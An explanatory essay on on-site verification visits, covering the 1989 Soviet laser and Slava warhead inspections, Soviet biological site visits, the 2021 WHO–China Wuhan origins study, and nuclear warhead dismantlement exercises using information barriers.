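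The visitors relied on their hosts' figures for laser power and did not measure it themselves. However, a host can misstate a laser's output more easily than it can disguise an uncooled mirror, a five-centimetre beam port or an electricity supply of five megawatts for the whole complex. Together, these three features made it very unlikely that the buildings housed a satellite-killing weapon.

Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989) reported that Pentagon analysts watched the visitors' videotape and said it confirmed what they had been saying for four years. The Pentagon was using the Soviet threat to satellites to justify a request for $94.5 million for similar weapons. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, made a better objection, that the Americans had taken a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger military effort. The site also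 contained a huge empty underground hall, which the hosts said they had built around 1970 for a high-powered laser and then abandoned. Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* (1989) reported that the hosts refused to discuss laser research elsewhere or open it to inspection. The visit disproved the drawing in the booklet, but it could not show that the Soviet Union had no laser weapons.

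### The warhead on the Slava

The Americans took their own detectors aboard a Soviet warship three days before they saw the lasers. The two countries were negotiating the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), and the Soviet side wanted it to limit nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships. American negotiators replied that nobody could tell these missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. The governments had agreed in December 1987 to run joint experiments on the problem, but they never ran them.

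Cochran (1989) wrote in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* that the US government opposed his experiment. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any of its ships carried nuclear weapons, and it feared setting a precedent for letting Soviet inspectors aboard.

Velikhov promised Cochran a real warhead. Yuli Khariton, the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, strongly objected, and Gorbachev overruled him. On 5 July 1989 the missile cruiser Slava was off Yalta with one nuclear-armed missile in its 16 launch tubes. The Soviet Navy had removed the rest and told the visitors that there were no other nuclear weapons on board.

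The hosts changed the terms twice. A month before the measurement, they told the Americans to stay at least five metres from the missile. The evening before, they limited the measurement to ten minutes. On the day, they let the team put a detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, while a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the time limit. Cochran recalls that he and his colleague Steve Fetter slipped in some "setup and calibration periods" first and collected data for about 24 minutes.

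Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a germanium crystal can measure those energies precisely enough to identify the material. Plutonium also emits neutrons. The American and Soviet teams tried seven detectors between them.

| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium detector | On the launch tube | Identified uranium and plutonium |
| Soviet germanium detector | On the launch tube | Detected the warhead in less detail |
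| Two portable sodium iodide detectors, one from each side | Close to the warhead | Detected it in less detail |
| Large Soviet sodium iodide detector | On a passing vessel | Detected the steel ship but not the warhead |
| Soviet gamma-ray "telescope" on a truck | On shore | Failed |
| Soviet neutron detector | On helicopters | Detected the warhead at about 30 and 76 metres |

Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, recorded 393 counts per second on the loaded tube, 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. To estimate how far off the detector could have been, they assumed that the signal weakens with the square of the distance:

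maximum range = r × √[(C − B) / (Cmin − B)]

Here r is the actual distance of 0.73 metres, C is the count of 393 per second, B is the natural background of about 22, and Cmin is the lowest count that inspectors would accept as a sign of a warhead. If the background were steady, a rise of 0.82 counts per second, measured over ten minutes, would be enough to detect a warhead at about 15 metres. But the background varied by a factor of two across the ship. If inspectors required the count to double, the range would fall to three metres. Looking for the particular energies of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 avoids most of this difficulty, since almost nothing else on a ship emits them. This method gave a range of about four metres above the launcher.

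The helicopters did much better. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones and found only one clear source of neutrons, in the zone that held the loaded launcher. At 30 metres the signal there was 6.9 counts per second above background, over their threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it was 2.9 against a threshold of 2.7, so the helicopter was near its limit. The Soviet Navy had already flown the system past American ships in 1978 and 1979, and the paper reports that it found nuclear weapons on some of them.

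The experiment also refuted a senior Soviet geochemist's claim that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away. The truck-mounted telescope that failed from the shore came from his institute.

Nobody had tried to hide the Slava's warhead, though. Both teams agreed that shielding could defeat detectors that only measure the radiation an object emits on its own, and a navy could leave its warheads on land during an inspection. The teams did not use "active" detectors on the Slava. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) describes these as more reliable because they fire neutrons or gamma rays at an object and detect the neutrons that fissile material gives off in response.

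The measurement revealed more than the hosts had agreed to show. It detected traces of an isotope that forms in nuclear reactors, so the Americans learned that the Soviet Union made warheads from recycled reactor uranium. Fetter and colleagues concluded that short measurements like theirs could not expose sensitive design details, because many designs fitted the data. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Cochran heard that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had compared the data with a library of American designs and inferred that the warhead had two stages. He thought this did the Soviet Union no harm, but the episode is a warning to hosts that what a visit gives away depends on what the visitors' colleagues at home already know.

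### Biological sites, 1991 to 1994

Visitors to the biological sites knew much more before they arrived. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described how Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, concealed a huge programme to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such work but did not provide for inspections. The American and British governments confronted Moscow privately, and in January 1991 Soviet officials let a joint team into four Biopreparat institutes, at Obolensk, Lyubuchany, Koltsovo and Leningrad.

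At Obolensk the hosts barred the team from some of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules, and argued with it over access to a chamber for testing how explosions spread germs. At Koltsovo technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said equipment for milling fine powders was for grinding salt. The visitors found no weapons, but they left convinced the programme existed.

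Soviet experts made a return visit in December 1991 to Fort Detrick, Dugway Proving Ground and other American sites. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, later said the trip convinced him that the Americans had told the truth, but that officials in Moscow wanted a report to the contrary. He moved to the United States in 1992.

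In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that the Soviet programme had existed, and he banned further work on it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement with much stronger terms than any of Velikhov's tours had offered. Each side could visit any non-military biological site at any time. Visitors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as commercial secrets were protected. The statement was a political commitment rather than a treaty.

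Western teams used these terms at Russian plants in late 1993 and early 1994. At Pokrov, officially a centre for animal vaccines, they saw hardened bunkers and equipment for incubating large numbers of eggs, which are commonly used to grow smallpox virus. Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The US Army had built one of these, at Vigo in Indiana, to make biological weapons during the Second World War, and later passed it to the company. Russian officials suggested that such places showed the United States still had a biological weapons capability. The companies had made no promises to Russia, and they did not want foreign visitors near their production processes. American drug manufacturers became wary of biological inspections in general.

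Neither side could win this argument by pointing to equipment. According to openDemocracy, making biological weapons takes much the same facilities as legitimate biotechnology, and the convention permits research into defences against them, so even a secret military laboratory may be legal. Fermenters at Pokrov and in Indiana could look alike, so visitors had to judge them by what they believed about the owners.

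Negotiators never agreed on rules for the next step, visits to military laboratories. Russia demanded strict reciprocity, while the Western governments thought only Russia had a recent illegal programme to explain. The process gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, before any Western team had entered the Russian defence ministry's biological sites at Kirov, Sergiev Posad and Yekaterinburg. American governments have continued to accuse Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

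### Why some visits settled an argument

The Slava experiment had the advantage of testing a narrow question, whether a detector could find a particular warhead in a particular launcher. Either result was possible, and two of the seven detectors failed. The question at Sary Shagan was nearly as narrow. At Shikhany, and in Russia after 1992, the hosts asked visitors to believe that nothing was hidden anywhere else, which they could not have proved by showing them more of the sites.

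Visitors who brought their own instruments were harder to accuse of gullibility. The Pentagon could dismiss the NRDC delegation's opinion of a laser, but anyone could reanalyse the spectrum from the Slava. The biological teams had the right to take samples, but this helped them less, because a trace of plague bacteria in a laboratory that studies plague vaccines has an innocent explanation.

Some visits became convincing only after other evidence emerged. A four-hour visit to the Krasnoyarsk building had confused the legal dispute over the site, which Katayev's note and Shevardnadze's admission later settled. Kremlin papers later showed that Soviet officials had kept Americans out of Sary Shagan because its equipment was old. Yeltsin's admission vindicated the team that had visited Biopreparat in January 1991. No comparable evidence has shown that the military part of the programme ended.

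### Gorbachev's wider policy

In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who organised the visits, credit the end of the Cold War to Gorbachev's pursuit of disarmament and his decision to let Eastern Europe go free, and say only that they and many others helped. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Losing those tanks would have hindered a Soviet leader planning an attack much more than allowing a radar tour.

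The fate of the ships' missiles supports this view. START did not limit them, although the two sides agreed on a separate, politically binding ceiling of 880 each. In December 1989, five months after the Slava experiment, General Colin Powell, the most senior American military officer, rejected Cochran's suggestion that both navies store their tactical nuclear weapons on land, arguing in part that nobody had found an effective way to verify it. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush ordered those weapons off American surface ships anyway, and Gorbachev reciprocated within days, with no agreed verification.

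The visits are hard to separate completely from Gorbachev's wider policy, because he personally approved the riskiest tours and used them to show that the policy was real. Cochran thought the visits' main value was political, since a demonstration in front of reporters and congressmen drew attention that a technical paper would not. The House's 1986 vote on nuclear testing fits that view, but the Reagan and Bush administrations were much harder to persuade.

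## Who holds the data and writes the findings: the 2021 WHO–China study in Wuhan

In January 2021, foreign scientists went to the Chinese city of Wuhan for a study of the origin of COVID-19 convened by the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. They worked largely from data that Chinese researchers had collected and wrote their conclusions jointly with their hosts, whereas the Americans aboard the Slava had used their own detector and published their own analysis. Four years later, the WHO was still asking China for missing information, and nobody had established whether the virus reached people from an animal or from a laboratory.

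### How WHO and China agreed the terms

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, the meeting of WHO's member states, asked the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to help identify the virus's animal source and its route to humans. The assembly suggested field missions but did not oblige China to admit anyone.

WHO sent an advance team to China in July. It agreed terms of reference with the Chinese government that divided the work into two phases (WHO, 2020). The first consisted of short studies of hospital records, stored blood, and the animals and goods sold in Wuhan's markets. The second would consist of longer studies, possibly in other countries. The terms left every hypothesis open but did not provide for a laboratory audit. The closest they came was a suggestion to test old blood samples from people at higher risk of exposure, such as laboratory workers.

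Chinese researchers began the first-phase studies before the foreign team arrived. WHO released details of the terms only on 5 November, according to National Geographic. Five days later, an American official complained that WHO had not negotiated the terms transparently or kept to the assembly's mandate (Nebehay, 2020, *U.S. denounces terms for WHO-led inquiry into coronavirus origins*).

The terms also gave China a say over who came. WHO advertised for experts in August, chose ten and sent China the list on 30 September. China replied two weeks later that it had no objection. Nothing in WHO's account suggests that China rejected anyone, but WHO chose the experts knowing that China could reject them.

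One of the ten was Peter Daszak, president of EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation. The annexes to the study's report (WHO, 2021) name EcoHealth as a collaborator of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the main laboratory suspected of a leak. WHO reviewed the members' declared interests and found that none compromised the work. A visitor who has worked with the host may know better what to ask, but sceptics have an obvious reason to discount the visitor's conclusions.

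The joint team had 17 Chinese members and 17 from abroad, including staff of WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health. Peter Ben Embarek, a food safety scientist at WHO, and Liang Wannian of Tsinghua University in Beijing led the team. Each of its three working groups had one Chinese and one foreign leader. According to the joint report from WHO (2021), all members had an equal say and the team reached all its conclusions jointly.

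### Twenty-eight days in Wuhan

The study ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The foreign members spent the first two weeks in quarantine and talked to their Chinese colleagues by video. Health rules still restricted them after that, so the two sides had to plan every trip in advance. They had seven days for site visits and spent half a day of that time at an exhibition about COVID-19.

Many of the first known patients had links to the Huanan seafood market, which officials had closed on 1 January 2020. The market's manager told the team that traders had sold no live animals there, and two local residents who had shopped there for decades said they had never seen any on sale. But according to the terms of reference, which China had agreed to, ten stallholders were trading live wild animals, including foxes and wild boar, in late December 2019. The team found fish tanks but no cages for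 mammals, which was weak evidence of what traders had sold because the market had been closed for a year.

The visit to the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 3 February lasted about three and a half hours, according to VOA News' *'Many Questions' After WHO Team Visits Wuhan Virology Lab* (2021). The institute's staff showed the visitors the high-security laboratory and described their research on bat coronaviruses. They said that blood samples taken from the coronavirus group in April 2019 and March 2020 contained no antibodies to the virus, and that they had kept a database of samples offline because of more than 3,000 cyberattacks. The visitors' notes record these answers but no check of the blood results or the database. The institute also asked the visitors to support its application to become a WHO collaborating centre, which was awkward because they had come partly to assess the institute.

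### A summary instead of the records

For the study, Chinese researchers had reviewed 76,253 records of respiratory illness in Wuhan from October and November 2019 and picked out 92 patients who might have had COVID-19. They tested the blood of 67, and all the results were negative. In Science's *‘Politics was always in the room.’* (2021), Ben Embarek said that the criteria for selecting the 92 had perhaps been too strict. The foreign members wanted to recheck all the records immediately, but the team postponed this after a heated discussion.

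The visitors also asked for data on the 174 people China had identified as falling ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said they wanted "line listings", which record what interviewers asked each patient and what the patient answered, usually without names. China provided only a summary, according to Business Recorder's *China refused to provide WHO team with raw data* (2021). The study's workplan had called for the team to review raw interview data from early cases and a line list of possible earlier ones.

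The summary showed that about half of the 174 patients had a link to the Huanan market. But on 30 December 2019 health officials had searched the city for patients with unexplained pneumonia, certain blood results and a history of contact with the market. Such a search is more likely to find patients with a market link than those without one. Line listings could have helped the team see how officials had found each patient, and whether the link was as common among patients found in other ways.

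Some data was missing for reasons other than China withholding it. Staff at two hospitals said they had destroyed early samples because regulations required it, and some possible earlier patients were unwilling or unable to give interviews. Dwyer said he did not know why the line listings were unavailable. The hosts held the only copies, so the visitors could not tell whether the reason was a shortage of time, a privacy rule or an attempt to hide something.

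### Four hypotheses and a joint verdict

The team considered four ways the virus could have reached people. For each, it listed arguments for and against and gave a rating on a five-point scale, which the joint report calls arbitrary. It did not consider deliberate release.

| Route | Joint rating | Further studies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| From one animal species through another to people | Likely to very likely | Yes |
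| Directly from an animal to people | Possible to likely | Yes |
| Through frozen or chilled food | Possible | Yes |
| Through a laboratory accident | Extremely unlikely | No |

The team's arguments for a laboratory accident were that such accidents happen, that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the virus's closest known relative (a 96.2% genome match), and that another Wuhan laboratory had moved to a site near the market on 2 December 2019. Its arguments against were that no laboratory had a record of a closely related virus from before the outbreak, that the Wuhan laboratories were well managed, and that their staff showed no sign of infection.

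Those points are relevant, but several depended on what the laboratories said about themselves. A laboratory that had caused the outbreak and wanted to hide it would probably give the same assurances as an innocent one. By the odds rule, such assurances should change a visitor's belief very little until someone checks the records behind them.

Ben Embarek told Science that the conversations in Wuhan had given the team "much more confidence" in its assessment. He also said that investigating further would require a formal audit, which the team had neither the mandate nor the tools to conduct. The team therefore gave its most emphatic rating to a hypothesis it was poorly equipped to test. The rating may be correct, but the visit could not justify that much certainty.

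The team judged the food hypothesis less strictly. Chinese officials had suggested that imported frozen food was a possible source. The joint report found no conclusive evidence that food transmits the virus and said contaminated imports would have been extraordinary in 2019, but it still rated the route "possible". A more plausible version of the hypothesis involved frozen meat from farmed wild animals, which traders at the market had sold. But Ben Embarek said that infection from imported goods in 2019 "was not a possible route of introduction".

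### The host's veto

All the conclusions were joint, so the Chinese and foreign scientists could each block a finding. But the Chinese scientists also controlled the data and worked under their government's scrutiny. Ben Embarek said that 30 to 60 Chinese colleagues took part, many of them not scientists, and that there was a lot of debate about how to word the findings.

He went further in a Danish television documentary that August. China Digital Times' *WHO Probe Leader Says Chinese Pressure Blocked Research Into Lab Accident Theory* quotes him as saying that the Chinese researchers at first wanted no mention of a laboratory in the report. The argument lasted until 48 hours before the mission ended, when his counterpart agreed to include the hypothesis if the team recommended no specific studies of it.

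WHO replied that Ben Embarek had given the interviews in March and April and that they did not change its position, according to the South China Morning Post. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said he had told the Washington Post that the interview was mistranslated, according to Tired Earth's *WHO*.

The joint report fits his account because it proposes further research on every route except the laboratory. However, Ben Embarek had earlier attributed this omission to the need for a formal audit. Dwyer said the team was unanimous about the laboratory and that its view "wasn't a political sop whatsoever". The evidence that bargaining affected the recommendations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affected the rating.

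Readers of a jointly worded report cannot tell which sentences the visitors would have written on their own. By contrast, when an AI company redacts an outside assessment, readers can at least see that something is missing.

### Reactions and the second phase

On 9 February 2021, WHO mission head Ben Embarek announced in Wuhan that the study rated a lab leak "extremely unlikely" (Ravelo, 2021, *Wuhan COVID-19 virus lab leak 'extremely unlikely': WHO mission head*). Three days later, Tedros said that all hypotheses remained open. He repeated this when WHO released the full report on 30 March, and called for further studies. The United States and 13 other governments said in a joint statement that the mission had "lacked access to complete, original data and samples" (U.S. Right to Know, *WHO leader and Wuhan Institute of Virology collaborator clashed in 'ugly' meeting*).

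China replied that it had been open. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Liang told diplomats from 29 European countries that China had invited WHO's experts and worked with them under the agreed terms. Foreign members of the team had also praised their hosts. JSChina's *WHO releases report on global tracing of COVID-19 origins* (2021) cites Daszak as saying the virology institute was more open than he had expected. Even Dwyer said WHO's staff felt they had received far more data than in the whole previous year.

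Both sides had a point, because they judged China by different standards. The 2020 terms did not provide for sharing patient-level records, so China could say it had honoured them. But a visit can follow its terms and still not give the visitors the evidence they need to answer their question.

In July 2021 Tedros said it had been "premature" to rule out a laboratory leak, as Udayavani's *WHO scientist in a documentary reveals, China pressured Covid-19 probe* reported. WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of Wuhan laboratories, and the Chinese government rejected the plan.

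### An assessment without a host

WHO then set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a panel of 27 experts from different countries. SAGO did not have to agree its wording with a host. It completed its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS‑CoV‑2* in June 2025, using scientific papers, intelligence statements and presentations by scientists.

SAGO concluded that the available evidence supported a jump from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species (Global News, 2025). But it could not establish the cause, and Tedros said a laboratory leak also remained possible. He said China had not provided hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, more details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories (CIDRAP, *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*).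 WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the virus's origin and had not received them.

The missing information could support or weaken either main hypothesis. For example, records of infected animals at the market would strengthen the case for an animal origin, and full laboratory records might make an accident look more or less likely.

SAGO was independent, so it could be frank about what it lacked, but it had no more power than the joint team to obtain raw data. A critic quoted by Inter Press Service (2025) said SAGO's report added "almost nothing" to what independent investigators had already found. In a later Nature article, *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's original members wrote that no one could be certain when, where or how the virus first infected people until more data became available.

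### Whether China would have accepted other terms

Ben Embarek defended the mission by saying it got studies done "that would otherwise not have been done". For a year, he said, it had been impossible even to put the laboratory hypothesis on a meeting's agenda. WHO needed permission to enter China, and agreeing the terms took many months, according to the Pulitzer Center. China's rejection of the second phase suggests that he was right about access, and that demanding laboratory audits in 2020 might well have prevented any visit.

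The visit also produced useful results. The team learned that the virus had been spreading well beyond the market in the second half of December 2019, and that some of the market's supply chains led to wildlife farms in provinces where bats carry related viruses.

This defence works better for the limits on access than for the verdict. WHO could have accepted a summary of the early cases and still published a list of all the team's requests and the hosts' responses. It could also have asked that the foreign members be allowed to issue a separate statement. Confidentiality helps visiting reviewers speak bluntly to nuclear reactor operators, but it would have been little use in Wuhan, where the purpose was to inform the public.

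The team could have left the laboratory hypothesis unrated without any extra access. But the Chinese members would have had to agree to that too, and according to Ben Embarek, they resisted even mentioning the laboratory until two days before the mission ended.

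## Showing a secret object without revealing it: nuclear warhead exercises

The foreign scientists in Wuhan received a summary of the early cases and could not check it against the records. Nuclear weapons experts have worked for decades on a harder version of this problem, in which the host can never show visitors the underlying data. A state may want to prove that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, or that its technicians have taken one apart, while keeping the design secret. The usual proposal is to give visitors only a yes-or-no answer, but to let them help design and check the machine that produces it.

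The secrecy is partly a legal duty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states with nuclear weapons must not help other states acquire them, and states without them must not accept such help. A Norwegian inspector who learned how a British warhead works could put both countries in breach. The radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal something about its design, which is why Russian laboratories later worried about the measurements on the Slava.

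In a 1960s project called Field Test 34, American officials studied whether instruments could show that material had really come from a dismantled weapon. According to *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), they concluded that visitors would almost certainly need some information about the weapon's design, and that a host might tamper with the equipment. Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the information visitors need and to make tampering harder.

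### A managed visit, step by step

Managed access means agreed steps, such as shrouding, set routes and escorts, that let visitors check a claim without learning secrets. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) give one of the fullest public accounts of it, having practised it in Norway in June 2009. Their UK–Norway Initiative, begun in 2007, was the first attempt at joint research on the subject by a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them.

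Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norwegians played Torland, a fictional nuclear power, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. This lowered the risk that British staff would reveal real secrets and let each side experience the other's difficulties. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the plutonium.

Torland began by declaring that it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and inviting Luvania to verify the dismantling of one. Inspectors can confirm only what the host has declared. If the host gives no indication of the plutonium's mass, for example, they cannot test whether the mass is right.

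The inspectors then made a preliminary visit in December 2008 to learn the layout of Torland's mock weapons laboratory and the timetable for the work. Both teams thought they had settled most questions, but when the inspectors returned six months later, the teams still had to negotiate over floor plans, photographs, serial numbers and the surfaces that seals would touch.

At the entrance to the secure area, the hosts checked each inspector's identity, took away phones and watches, and used a metal detector to search for hidden devices. They issued numbered notepads and read the notes before the inspectors left. Inside, they covered sensitive objects with shrouds, marked off forbidden zones and escorted the inspectors everywhere. The hosts supplied all the instruments and took the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched.

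Before the dismantling started, the inspectors had the rooms swept for hidden radioactive material. They used gamma-ray and neutron monitors because a shield that stops one kind of radiation may let the other through. They then monitored everyone and everything that went in or out, except the sealed containers that were supposed to hold the bomb or its parts. They repeated the sweep at the end in case the hosts had left something behind.

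Seals on doors and containers would show whether anyone had opened them. The hosts supplied the seals, so they could have secretly replaced a broken one with a copy. To prevent this, the inspectors spread glue mixed with glitter on each seal, which gave it a random pattern that would be very hard to reproduce. They photographed the pattern and later compared old and new photographs by switching between them on a screen, where any difference would show as a flicker. They made the comparison in an office outside the secure area, using their own software.

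The dismantling took several days, and the inspectors never saw it. At agreed points the hosts brought out the bomb's core, known as the "pit", in a new sealed container. An information barrier confirmed that this container held the declared material. Ordinary detectors confirmed that the other containers held nothing radioactive, so those containers could leave the building. Both teams signed a record of each step, and the pit went into a monitored store. Luvania wrote a report, and Torland added its comments.

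The inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object, which Torland called an Odin bomb, through the whole process. But this chain of custody could not show that the object had been an Odin bomb to begin with. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialisation problem". The inspectors had seen the object's outer casing and some censored documents, but a state able to build a bomb could also build a dummy and forge documents for it.

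### From detector to green light

The information barrier in the Norwegian exercise had a detector attached to a box of electronics with a green and a red light. American, Russian and international experts had already designed a more elaborate machine for plutonium, called the AVNG. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes it.

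The operator puts a container into a shielded chamber. A germanium detector like the one used on the Slava records the gamma rays, and a second instrument counts neutrons that arrive close together, since fission releases several at once. Computers calculate properties of the plutonium, such as its mass, from these measurements. Another unit compares each property with an agreed threshold. Only the yes-or-no result passes through a one-way link to the display outside.

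The designers left out everything the machine didn't need. Its computers have no hard drives, and their programs are stored on chips that nobody can rewrite. The secret measurements exist only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone opens the machine during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

The experts agreed to test for three attributes: the container had to hold plutonium, the plutonium had to be of the kind used in weapons, and its mass had to exceed a threshold. They had not set the threshold by 2001 and expected it to vary with the stock of material.

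The test for weapons plutonium compares two isotopes. Bomb designers want plutonium-239, but the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up in it. The experts set the threshold at one atom of plutonium-240 to ten of plutonium-239. The detector shows each isotope's gamma rays as a separate peak, so the computer can calculate:

ratio = (C240 / k240) ÷ (C239 / k239)

C is the number of gamma rays counted in a peak, and k is the number the detector should count for each atom of the isotope that emits them. The value of k depends on how fast the isotope decays, how often it emits that gamma ray and how much the container absorbs.

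Suppose the plutonium is 93% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240. The ratio is 6/93, or about 0.065, and the light is green. If the shares are 80% and 16%, the ratio is 0.2 and the light is red. A visitor who sees green learns that the ratio is below 0.1, but not whether it is 0.065 or 0.03.

Measurement error matters most near the threshold. If the machine's readings have a standard deviation of 0.01, it will wrongly show red in about one in 4,000 tests of plutonium with a true ratio of 0.065, and in about one in six when the true ratio is 0.09.

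The host also has to limit how many thresholds the visitors can test. If they could choose a new threshold for each test, they could keep halving the possible range and learn the ratio to within 0.001 after seven tests. The two sides therefore need to agree on the threshold before the visit and build it into the machine.

### A real warhead core at Los Alamos

On 16 August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, used an information barrier on a real pit while Russian officials watched. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* lists six attributes that the machine tested. Besides the three already described, these were the plutonium's symmetry, its age and the absence of oxide.

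The Americans chose a mass threshold of 500 grams. They had already made public that every American pit with plutonium has at least that much, so a green light revealed nothing new. To test for symmetry, they surrounded the object with eight banks of neutron detectors and required that no bank's reading differ from the average by more than 15%.

The Americans first ran the machine in an open mode, with the data visible, on two samples that were not secret: a lopsided stack of plates made of plutonium rich in plutonium-240, and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. This let the Russians see how the machine dealt with objects that should fail some of the tests. The Americans then switched to the secure mode and measured the pit, which had the declared characteristics of weapons-grade plutonium.

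Next, the Russians picked one of the two open samples, the oxide, for the Americans to measure again in secure mode. This step would have exposed a machine rigged to show green whenever the data were hidden, but not one with a hidden switch that responded only to the pit's container. The Russians could examine the equipment closely afterwards, but they had not built it and could not take it home.

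The demonstration was more demanding than most of the later exercises, because the visitors came from a rival nuclear power and the object was a real weapon component. It showed that a machine could check a pit for the agreed properties without displaying secrets. It did not show whether the Russians could have relied on the results under a treaty.

### Why each side suspects the machine

The host needs to check that the machine leaks nothing, which is called certification, and the visitor needs to check that its answers are true, which is called authentication. Each check makes the other harder because it gives one side a chance to tamper with the machine. The visitor could hide a recorder in it, and the host could add a switch that turns a red light green. Whichever side has the machine last could undo the other's checks.

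Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's side of a project with the United States and Russia, wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the host country would have to manufacture and certify every instrument used on its territory. Authentication was then the agency's hardest task. Inspectors normally test an instrument on samples like the material they plan to measure, but real warhead parts are secret, so they would have to use samples that might be quite different.

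Even accidental faults were hard to find. Langner and colleagues report that the American prototypes had intermittent problems in secure mode that did not occur in open mode, where engineers could see what was going wrong. They suggested a private screen to show error codes to the host. The visitors would then need assurance that the host could not use the screen to tamper with the machine, so the experts proposed another one-way link.

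The British and Norwegian engineers tried to get round the problem by designing their machine together. They built it from ordinary commercial parts and made it easy to take apart. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to swap any module for a spare and can then examine the one removed. For instance, if the host supplies five copies of a module, one of them rigged, and inspectors pick one at random to use and examine the other four, the rigged module has a one-in-five chance of ending up in the machine and a four-in-five chance of being examined.

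With this method, inspectors cannot examine the most important part, the data-processing module, after use because it handles the secret measurements. They have to rely on examining other modules like it. Attestation, which engineers can use to prove which AI model a computer is running, presents a related difficulty because the visitor has to trust the hardware that signs the report.

Even close allies quarrelled over authentication. In 2010 and 2011 the United States and Britain rehearsed the dismantling of a warhead from a fictional country, "Avalonia", while monitors from "Tachonia" watched. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the two teams first negotiated the equipment and then the rules for using it. The monitors did not expect to have to explain why they accepted or rejected equipment. The hosts wanted an equal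 say, partly because a botched check could lead to a false accusation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the monitors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling", and the hosts began to doubt that the monitors wanted to cooperate.

### Why nobody used the Trilateral Initiative

The AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. The United States had already placed ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA monitoring in 1993, but it could withdraw them at any time. Under the new scheme, each country would still choose what to submit, but it could never withdraw the material or refuse inspections.

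The negotiators considered four levels of ambition, which Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, sets out.

| Level | What the IAEA would verify |
|---|---|
| 1 | Material that no longer had any secret properties |
| 2 | Secret material, without establishing whether it came from a warhead |
| 3 | That each object was a warhead or warhead part of a stated model |
| 4 | The whole process, from the removal of warheads from their missiles or other weapon systems |

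They chose level two, which avoided the initialisation problem because the IAEA would not have to say whether an object had ever been part of a warhead. A host that submitted a fake warhead part would still have to put real weapons-grade plutonium in it, and would permanently lose the use of that plutonium. But the IAEA could not have told anyone how many warheads the host had dismantled.

The negotiators also needed to decide how many containers to check. They assumed that secretly taking back about 1% of the material could signal a strategic change. If 1% of a large stock of containers were false, inspectors would have to test about 300 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The machine would also have to be very reliable. If it wrongly showed red once in every hundred tests, 300 tests would produce about three false alarms.

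By November 2001 the two governments were close to settling a model legal agreement and had a storage site in mind in each country. In its final report in 2002, the working group found "no technical problem" that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. The governments declared the work a success and ended it, but neither later submitted material under the scheme.

Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) are less positive about the technology in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*. They write that the parties had dealt only with plutonium and had not resolved how to authenticate the equipment or what would count as irreversible. Shea himself wrote in 2001 that significant work remained before either the host country or the IAEA could accept the machine, and that nobody had agreed who would pay for inspections. The machine was not ready to use, though the final report may still be right that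 nothing made the task impossible.

These gaps would have delayed the first inspections, but they do not explain why the governments stopped, since no test had shown that the machine could not work. Shea blames politics. In a later talk he said the new American and Russian administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". A separate American–Russian agreement in 2000 to dispose of plutonium had already drawn attention away from the initiative. President George W. Bush's administration then rejected a list of disarmament steps that included it, and Vladimir Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor.

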